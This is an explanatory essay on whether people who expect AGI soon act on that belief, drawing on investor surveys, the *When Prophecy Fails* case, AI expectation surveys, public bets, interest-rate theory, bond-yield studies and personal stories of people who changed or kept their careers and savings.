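Careless answers partly explain the weak link between what people predict and what they do. If people enter numbers that don't quite match their opinions, the link will look weaker than it is. Giglio and colleagues could correct for this because they had asked about the same belief in two ways, once as a single expected return and once as probabilities for five ranges of return. The correction raised the estimate from 0.69 to 1.18, which is still less than a fifth of the benchmark.

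Much of the remaining gap comes from inattention, infrequent trading and lack of confidence:

| Investors | Extra points in stocks for each extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.64 |
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 |
| Trade more than 4% of it a month | 1.76 |
| Have little confidence in their forecast | 0.81 |
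| Are extremely confident in it | 1.45 |
| Log in often, trade often, are extremely confident and have a tax-advantaged account | 3.55 |
| Merton's model | 6.25 |

The 3.55 figure is close to what the model predicts for a somewhat more cautious investor, with a γ of about 7. But few people met all four conditions, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6.

Taxes can discourage people from acting on their forecasts, because those who sell stocks at a profit may owe tax on the gain. Among investors with both an ordinary and a tax-advantaged account, the holdings in the tax-advantaged account matched their forecasts somewhat better (1.42 against 1.20).

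Acting less on an uncertain forecast can be reasonable. An investor who predicts an 8% return but suspects that her whole view of the market may be wrong has good reason to hold fewer stocks than someone who is sure of 8%. Forgetting to log in to an investment account, by contrast, would weaken the link between belief and action even for someone who was certain.

In the trading records, a change in an investor's forecast hardly helped to predict whether she would trade before the next survey. But when she did trade, she tended to trade in the direction of her forecast. Among people who traded, the link between forecasts and the size of the change in holdings was about three times as strong as in the whole sample. It was stronger still when a large amount of new money had just arrived in the account and had to be allocated.

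During the stock market crash of March 2020, the investors' average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. Merton's model implies that they should have moved about 25% of their portfolios out of stocks in response, but they changed their portfolios only slightly.

The programmer's pension is an even worse guide to her beliefs. Giglio and colleagues cite earlier research on Vanguard customers whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan. After a year, 89% of them still had all their money in the default investment. If the programmer's employer deducts her contribution from her salary each month, she isn't prompted to reconsider it and may keep contributing for years after her opinion has changed. Her friend would learn more from a choice she can't avoid making, such as what to do with a bonus or how much to contribute when she joins a new employer's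 plan.

The study is observational, so something else about optimists, such as a good experience with stocks in their youth, might explain part of the link. It is still the best evidence here on ordinary forecasts, but it probably overstates how closely people act on a forecast about AGI. Investors who expect stocks to rise know what to do and can do it in a few minutes, while someone who expects AGI has no equally obvious step to take.

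### When the date passes

People's actions may also influence their beliefs. If the programmer left her career because she expected AGI by 2029, she might find it harder to admit in 2030 that she was wrong. The most famous evidence for this effect is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

*When Prophecy Fails* describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. The messages said that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. Psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off.

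According to the book, the committed believers avoided publicity before that night but sought it eagerly afterwards, because winning converts would reassure them that they had been right. Festinger made the case part of his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. The book's account became a standard explanation of how religious movements survive failed predictions.

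Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the main claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, sent editors an announcement of the flood in August. The book says no one published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Martin had tried to win over local high school students, and the group was planning a book of her teachings.

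Kelly also found that the psychologists judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a man came to the house to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats this as part of a period with little recruiting. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining the prophecy to an air force sergeant. The book presents this as an example of the group's new energy.

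Riecken's part in the events is even more damaging, because the book's most striking evidence that believers cling to a failed prediction came from people whom he, one of its authors, had just urged to keep believing. The group revered him as "Brother Henry", and Martin had called him the favourite son of God. On the night of the failed rescue he ridiculed her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead spoke about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, and then wrote down the message that the flood had been cancelled.

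The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught for decades under the name Sister Thedra, and Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the 24 books of her teachings.

Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence that everyone abandoned the prophecy is weaker, because he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and he infers what they and the lesser-known members came to believe mostly from their silence. Some members kept believing for at least a few days, and Martin and the Laugheads still believed in messages from space after they stopped promoting the flood.

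Later researchers mostly did not find the burst of recruiting that the book describes when they studied other groups. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. After failed predictions, the Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm, and the Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less. But the Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed predictions, so such failures don't always destroy a movement.

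Laughead's history is still useful for judging the charge of inconsistency. Shortly before the flood was due, his university dismissed him for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believed her at the time, but it wasn't evidence about whether a flood was coming, and it didn't keep him preaching the flood after the date passed. Similarly, when people give up careers because they expect AGI, their sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere, but their forecast needs separate support.

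### What AI surveys have measured

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The August 2026 survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results.

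The gap was just as wide when people considered their own jobs. On average, American workers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their hours, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

None of the four key findings that Sacher and colleagues list covers what respondents have done about their expectations, such as saving more, retraining or changing jobs, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many have acted on them. It does help show what acting on them would involve.

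For most Americans, acting on their predictions would involve very little. Many more of them expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery than expect it to take over most of their own work. Suppose a nurse thinks AI will cure a disease by 2030 and will handle a quarter of her hours. Only the second belief bears on her career, and it gives her no reason to leave nursing. If Todd is right about partial automation, her pay may even rise.

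Many of Anthropic's staff expect their own work to be largely automatable in about four years, but staying in their jobs can be consistent with that belief. A high salary is a reason to stay while it lasts, and someone who wants to influence how AI develops may think Anthropic is the best place to do so. Their beliefs may have led them to work at Anthropic, and working there could also have shaped their beliefs, because staff see new models early and have a financial interest in the company's success. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

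Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to reason the same way about jobs and to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. This makes it less likely that the staff's forecasts are unconnected to the rest of their thinking.

The researchers also used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for the American economy in 2030. According to PyTorchKR, the median was 5.4% for American adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff, both far above the 2 or 3% that Americans are used to. Respondents did not have to predict growth directly, so many would probably be surprised by the rate their answers implied.

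That suggests another innocent explanation for conduct that doesn't fit a forecast. The programmer may sincerely expect AGI by 2029 but not have worked out how it would affect interest rates, house prices or her pension. She would not be weak-willed, and she might change her plans after working out those effects.

### Volunteers on forums

Some people describe their own behavior in online discussions, but they are a self-selected group. Most of those who described their lives in reply to CyrilB were carrying on much as before. The title *No one in my org puts money in their pension* suggests the opposite, but it describes a single workplace.

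Selection can distort such reports a great deal. Suppose that 10% of people who expect AGI soon have changed their lives drastically, and that they are five times as likely as the others to write a report. Then 36% of the reports will come from people who have made drastic changes. These people could also be underrepresented, because someone who has moved to a cabin or is working 80 hours a week may have stopped reading forums. We can't correct for either bias without knowing who stayed silent.

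The reports are more useful for showing people's reasons. A survey that recorded only whether people had changed jobs would have counted the university teacher who replied to CyrilB as failing to act on his beliefs, without recording that he loves his work.

### Changing the forecast and watching what follows

An experiment can separate the effect of a belief from the traits of the people who hold it by changing the belief at random. A researcher could show a randomly chosen half of a group of savers the forecasts of specialists who expect AGI soon, show the other half nothing, and compare their pension contributions six months later. Optimism, occupation and wealth would be about the same in both halves. Payroll records would be better than asking people what they plan to do, since people can easily say they intend to save more without doing so.

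The average result could hide the effect of the forecasts. Suppose everyone starts by saving 10% of their pay, and the forecasts convince the people who see them that AGI is near. Half of those people expect it to bring abundance and cut their saving to 8%. The other half expect it to take their jobs and raise their saving to 12%. The average is still 10%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the forecasts had no effect, although everyone who saw them had acted on them.

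Before showing anyone the forecasts, the researcher therefore also needs to ask what each person thinks AGI would do to wages and savings. Comparing people who gave the same answer would then reveal both responses. This comparison could still mislead if the forecasts also made people afraid of extinction, since fear might change their spending whatever date they expected. Showing a third group the same warnings with a later date would help separate the effect of fear from the effect of the date.

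## Bets, loans and market prices as tests of belief

Sceptics often challenge people who say AGI is near to bet on it, because a bet costs them money if the forecast is wrong. Ramsey's idea that the odds a person will accept show how confident she is works tolerably well for elections. AGI is harder to bet on, because its arrival could kill the winner or make her so rich that she has no use for the winnings.

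### Paying the pessimist first

Suppose Alice bets Bob that the world will end within a year. If she is right, nobody will be left to pay her, so she can only lose, however sure she is. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way around this, which *Betting on bad futures* describes. Bob pays Alice at the start, so she can spend the money before the agreed date. If the world still exists on that date, she pays him back with a premium.

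Another economist, Bryan Caplan, made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had drafted. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface that day.

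Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain from the bet if his expected repayment is less than the $100 he received. If *p* is his credence that AI will end the world before the debt is due in 2030, his expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), which is below $100 when *p* is above 50%. But because he has 13 years to pay, he may discount the repayment. At 2% a year on top of inflation, the $200 debt is equivalent to about $155 in 2017, and the bet is better than doing nothing when *p* is above about 35%.

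A believer who could borrow at 2% should turn the bet down, however confident he is that the world will end. If he borrowed $100 from a bank, he would owe $129 in 2030 if the world survived, compared with $200 under the bet, and he would owe nothing either way if it didn't. Doubling in 13 years amounts to 5.5% a year, so the bet is worth taking only if other lenders charge more than that. Caplan similarly called it primarily a bet that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. Scott Sumner, also an economist, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world, and answered that it put two prominent people on record.

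Yudkowsky's reason for betting makes the terms an even worse guide to his credence. In 2016 he lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked, half joking, for Caplan to bet against him that the world would survive. He warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the date.

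For nine years nobody else took Caplan's terms. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn then accepted $250 from him and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Since Colbourn has less than four years to repay, he is borrowing at a rate of at least about 19% a year.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier and larger bet, made in 2024 between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn promised to pay €20,000 if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo wanted a return of at least 5% a year, which over the period of the bet comes to €1.20 for each euro. Colbourn had promised two euros for each one, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the money to arrive. Grilo put the risk of extinction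 at about one in ten million a year, so he was mainly betting that Colbourn would pay.

Colbourn said he could get loans secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. Borrowing €10,000 that way would have left him owing about €14,200 at the end, although the rate could have risen and he would have had to tie up collateral. He said his main motive was to show how serious he was. Betting on worse terms than a loan is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show what probability he had in mind.

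### Wagers on earlier milestones

Most people who bet on AI dates choose a milestone that should come before any catastrophe, so that the winner can still collect. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu offered such a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a response to a post that gave a probability above 30% to extremely dangerous AI being three to seven years away. Their seven milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams; a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad; a robot that could load and empty a dishwasher without breaking anything; and a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They offered even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by January 1, 2026. For 2030 they wanted odds of three to one in their favour.

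Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett concluded that the bet had been bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. He had taken other people's word that one of the mathematics benchmarks was hard, but when he read the problems himself, he found many of them simple. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years, because he thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy.

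The terms had also puzzled some of the believers. Someone who sees a 30% chance of dangerous AI within a few years has no reason to accept an even bet on it. She might have given the bet's milestones a 50% chance, since they were easier to reach than dangerous AI, but she would have needed to give them more than 75% to accept the 2030 bet. Barnett took the other side of that bet although he thought he would probably lose. He stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

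The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, bet on harder tasks. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, lists ten, from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

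At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance of being right. A note added later warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Brundage's beliefs are also hard to infer, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the winner gets only a say in where the loser's money goes.

The largest recent wager, made in August 2026, is about economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises to at least 15% above its peak from a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession won't count. AI systems will be excluded from the population figure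 even if statisticians start including them.

This table shows how confident each believer has to be to gain on average, ignoring interest and any change in what money is worth to them:

| Believer | Event | Deadline | Could lose | Could gain | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI ends the world | Start of 2030 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| Colbourn (2024 bet) | AI kills everyone | End of 2027 | €10,000 | €10,000 | 50% |
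| Forum member | Two of seven milestones | Start of 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Another forum member | Two of seven milestones | Start of 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| MacAskill and others | 15% growth | End of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

Few wagers on AI have reached their deadlines. Wyeth's bet with Kokotajlo on task lengths went in favour of faster progress. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks that forecast false. Because there are so few results, and sceptics and believers both choose which bets to offer, the results so far are weak evidence about who is right about AGI.

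### What a refusal shows

Suppose a sceptic offers the programmer an even $1,000 bet on whether AGI will arrive within five years. With a credence of 0.55, she should expect to gain $100 by betting that it will. That is little reward for agreeing on terms, finding a judge and keeping track of the bet until 2031.

Small doubts can wipe out the gain. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the sceptic won't pay (counterparty risk), her chance of collecting drops to 44% and she should refuse. She should also refuse if AGI would make a dollar worth a fifth less to her, whether because she would be richer or because she might not live to spend it. If she were 95% sure, she could accept unless winning made a dollar almost worthless. So refusing this bet is weak evidence against a credence of 55% and much stronger evidence against 95%, as long as she expects money to keep some value.

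The growth bet has the same problem. Its terms imply a 20% probability of fast growth if a dollar is worth the same to everyone whatever happens. But if a dollar is worth half as much after explosive growth, MacAskill's side must put that probability above a third to expect to gain. A sceptic on Moll's side who put it at 30% could still offer the bet and expect to gain, because they would pay out in dollars that are worth less. No money is held in escrow either, so each side is relying on the other's reputation for more than seven years.

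Vague terms give people another reason to refuse a bet. Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who thinks AI may change the world economy dramatically. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, it is plausible that world output or another measure has changed enough. Caplan decides what is plausible, under the terms he quotes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Someone who didn't trust him would be right to decline, even if she agreed with Karnofsky about AI.

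The stakes in these bets are usually small compared with what people have already risked in other ways. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and apologised for not offering more. Its writer had given up a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety, and he described his lost income as "a bet against the universe". The $1,000 offer added almost nothing to the evidence that he was sincere.

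Betting still makes people define their claims. Moll and MacAskill had to decide whether a recovery from a recession would count as explosive growth, and Barnett had to recognize that he was betting on exams. Someone who believes AGI is near but refuses every bet can be asked to name the event, the date and the odds at which she would switch sides.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Some people think investors have already made this bet on a huge scale. In "AGI and the EMH" (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AGI soon. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market reliably.

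People who expect AGI to make them rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In both cases there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to offer more for it. A standard formula for the real interest rate *r* is roughly

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + *m*

where ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, θ is how much people dislike having less in some years than in others, and *m* is the yearly risk that everyone dies. (In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the risk of death is part of ρ.) With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, gives 31%.

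Extinction risk raises interest rates just as directly. Suppose lenders would want $103 next year in return for $100 today if they were sure to be alive. If there is a 5% chance that everyone will be dead, they have only a 95% chance of collecting, so they need $103 ÷ 0.95, or about $108.40. The yearly rate rises from 3% to 8.4%, an increase of about five percentage points.

Chow and colleagues put several AI timelines into a model that allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In their model, economic growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year if the AI is safe. They gave a 15% chance that it is unsafe, in which case everyone dies.

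| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years.

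The added interest is close to the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, which is about 13% in the last row of the table. In the model, whether people expect to be dead or very rich afterward hardly affects the rate, because a saved dollar would be worth little to them either way. Raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The last two rows assume that the yearly risk stays high for 30 years. In the pension calculation, the programmer's yearly risk fell sharply after 2029, leaving a 29% chance of no AGI before her retirement. If every investor agreed with her, and money lost all its value when AGI arrived, a 30-year bond would sell for 29% of its usual price. Its yield would be only about four percentage points higher than usual, even though her median date for AGI is three years away.

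The theory has some support from past behaviour. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, though Chow and colleagues caution that these observations overlap in time and aren't independent. Their evidence on the risk of death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies are good evidence that people plan differently when they expect to die young, but the people in them were responding to a diagnosis or a treatment, which is a much firmer basis for planning than a disputed forecast.

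### Defer to the market or trade against it

Anyone who expects AGI soon can therefore either treat low interest rates as evidence against her forecast and move it later, or conclude that investors are wrong, in which case she should be able to profit from their mistake.

Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so one way to profit from a rise is to sell bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. If real rates rose by three points, a bond with a single payment 20 years away would lose about 45% of its value. Chow and colleagues put the total at stake in American government bonds at around $1 trillion. They mention that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

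The other way is to borrow and spend the money now, perhaps on AI safety work. In the simplest example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct within a year, and she can borrow at zero interest. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay $5 on average. Borrowing would be worth it to her at any interest rate below 100%.

#### Whether other people notice in time

Even if bonds are mispriced, an investor who bets on higher rates gains only if rates rise while she still has a use for the profit. For example, an asset that pays $100 the day after AGI makes money worthless would be of no use to its last owner. Nobody who understood this would buy it from the previous owner, and by the same reasoning nobody would pay for it today.

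For that to happen, many other people must also come to expect AGI soon, do so early enough, and respond by saving less. Households that fear losing their wages may save more instead, as in Maresca's earlier model, in which wealth determines who gains from AGI. Worldwide savings are so large that a few rich believers can't move the rate by spending more. It would probably take tens of millions of households. On this view, long-term rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

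Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers needn't foresee anything, as long as professional traders do. That works if the traders expect to sell at a profit before AGI arrives. Suppose the programmer thinks that if AGI arrives within five years, there is a one-in-five chance that rates will rise at least a year beforehand. By her forecast, the trade then has only an 11% chance of paying off in time (0.55 × 0.2). She might reasonably refuse it, and a friend would be wrong to conclude from her refusal that she doubted AGI was near.

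Rohit Krishnan answers in his newsletter, Strange Loop Canon, that believers who say no trade is possible are claiming both that they are right and that they can't persuade anyone else before the world ends. A believer who can persuade people should expect prices to move toward her view, and could buy options that pay out in a crash, or bet on higher interest rates or more volatile markets. Buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, as some believers did, is a bet that AI will be important but not that it will be deadly.

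This is a fair challenge to people who campaign about AI risk and expect to succeed. But a campaigner may succeed too late to profit, and short sellers can run out of money while waiting. Krishnan accepts the risk of running out of money. He also thinks there is nothing to bet on if doom comes so suddenly that nobody can detect it even an hour beforehand, and says he changed his mind about this while working through the question.

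The strength of the market evidence therefore depends on how AGI would arrive. Several years of visibly faster growth would give investors time to react and believers time to collect on their bets, but a sudden jump would not. Patel's change of mind in 2026 shows that informed opinion can shift within months, but he is a podcaster, so it doesn't show that bond traders would change their minds as quickly.

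#### Whether a believer can borrow

A believer who borrows gets the money at once, whether or not anyone else notices. Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met anyone who expected doom and claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He argued that such people obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

Most households can't borrow on the terms this requires. Suppose the programmer takes out a five-year loan of $30,000 at 12% interest, with payments of about $667 a month starting the next month. If the world ends after three years, she will have paid back $24,000, so she comes out only $6,000 ahead. If it doesn't, she pays about $10,000 in interest. Even if she values a dollar equally in every month, she needs to be about 63% sure that the world will end in three years for the loan to be worth taking. A loan with no payments until 2030 would suit her much better,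 but few banks offer one without collateral.

Caplan's word "massively" also matters. Someone who borrows ten times her income and gives doom a 60% chance has, by her own estimate, a 40% chance of financial ruin. She may care more about avoiding ruin than about a few years of luxury, and she may not want luxury at all.

Another objection is that lenders can read the same forecasts as borrowers, and if they also expect the world to end, they will withdraw their money. Under the theory, this is part of why rates should rise, but it means a believer can borrow at low rates only while lenders disagree with her. Lenders may also ration credit instead of raising rates, because very high rates attract borrowers who don't plan to repay. Quoted interest rates could then understate how frightened people were in a real panic about AI.

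None of this is an excuse for a believer with a large income, a valuable house and a 90% credence in doom by 2030. She could remortgage on ordinary terms and leave most of the debt unpaid if she turned out to be right. If she has no moral objection to this but still doesn't do it, it is reasonable to ask her Caplan's question.

### What bond yields have done

The formula assumes that expected growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to bondholders. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues concede some exceptions. If AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, people may value an extra dollar as much as ever. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

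Uncertainty about who gains can even reverse the effect. Suppose a saver thinks AGI is equally likely to quadruple her consumption or halve it, so that on average it more than doubles. If a dollar is worth half as much to her each time her consumption doubles, an extra dollar will be worth a quarter as much as it is now in the good case and twice as much in the bad one. The average is 1.125 times what it is worth now, so she should save more, and if most savers are like her, rates will fall. In a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, whereas in his earlier model rates rose.

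Evidence from bond prices fits the simple theory badly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, since revised to cover more releases), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If releases make investors expect AGI sooner, long-term yields should rise. On average they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

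Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. The median forecast for AGI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group. The changes around the second group were too small to distinguish from chance.

To check whether the overall fall was a coincidence, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that falls this unusual would occur by chance about 4% of the time when counting 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time when counting 30. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time but keeps the spacing of the releases, gave 8% for the 15-day window and 15% for the 30-day window.

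The pattern is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming, because 16 of the 30 release dates were in 2025 and the periods around them overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this as well as they could, and the falls remained when they dropped up to three releases or controlled for other economic news.

It is much less clear what investors were thinking. In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered the growth they expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. If nothing had offset them, 30 such falls would have reduced that yearly chance by about three points. That is hard to believe because, according to Chow and colleagues, investors had priced in very little chance of either outcome in 2022.

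Under the other explanations, yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about AI. The gains may go to shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, or to rich households that save most of what they earn. Howard Kung and two colleagues propose instead that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents their explanation as an alternative to reading falling yields as bad news for AI optimists. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. This pattern is easier to explain if investors care about who will collect the profits as well as how capable AI has become.

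The general level of interest rates is no easier to interpret. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, who co-wrote "AGI and the EMH" with two other economists, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated how AI will affect rates, and cite one governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly lowering the underlying rate. Forces like these could hide a modest rise caused by AI, but not a rise of 13 points.

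How far the programmer should move her date depends mainly on whether she thinks investors would see AGI coming. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that rates would show no clear sign of AGI if it were more than five years away, and a 70% chance if it were nearer. If she hadn't already taken rates into account, her credence that AGI is within five years should fall from 55% to about 47%. If she instead thinks investors would almost certainly have noticed by now, and lowers the 70% to 20%, her credence should fall to about 20%.

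## People who expect AGI soon and what they did with their lives

A number of people who expect AGI soon have publicly described why they quit or kept their jobs, which surveys and bond prices can't show. Some gave up careers, degrees or savings plans. Others still work at the companies whose products they fear, or continue with ordinary jobs and family life.

Their stories, like the forum replies, can't show how common each response is, because journalists look for people who have done something surprising. People may also explain a choice years later with reasons they didn't have at the time. The cases are more useful for seeing how people with similar beliefs come to act so differently.

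### People who changed course

Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now its president. As Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares said on a podcast that he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't paid into his 401(k) for ten years. When the interviewer asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in a decade, he said it looked that way to him.

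His behaviour fits his forecast. A 50% risk per decade leaves only a one-in-eight chance that he could use money saved for thirty years, and ordinary investment growth wouldn't make up for odds that low. But the untouched account is weaker evidence than it seems, because he opened it at Google and Americans can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. He would have had to start saving somewhere else, and he may not have done so simply out of habit. People who leave Google for a nonprofit also tend to have less money to save.

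His career is better evidence. He has spent twelve years trying to prevent a catastrophe that he predicts but doesn't consider inevitable. But his 2026 estimate covers the following ten years, so we can't tell from it how worried he was when he left Google.

Soares doesn't save for retirement, and Elon Musk advises other people not to, although Musk expects AI to bring abundance. He predicts that AI will surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). But Musk is the richest person in the world and wouldn't need a pension whatever he expected, so his own savings aren't evidence of what he believes.

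Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* described several milder cases in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and was then in his late twenties, wasn't paying into his 401(k) either, but his reason differed from Soares's. He was worried about an armed conflict or some other disaster involving AI, and he wanted his money within reach because it would be very useful in such a future. American savers can often get at their retirement accounts early, so his reason for avoiding one was weaker than it seems, but he may still have acted on it.

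Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon had no college fund for their children, who were eight and six. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, and Sharon said the children weren't going to college. Friends looked at them as if they were crazy. They spent some of the money they weren't saving on a very expensive holiday, which was out of character for Sharon, who had managed companies' finances and budgeted all her life.

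They didn't need to be certain for this to make sense. Their older child would turn 18 in about ten years, by which time a dollar growing at 5% a year becomes $1.63. If the money were useless to them unless the child went to college, saving would beat spending only if they were more than 61% sure the child would go. A 40% chance that college would have become pointless would then be enough to justify the holiday. The real threshold for saving is lower, because they could spend the fund on something else. If they were wrong, they could start saving late or borrow.

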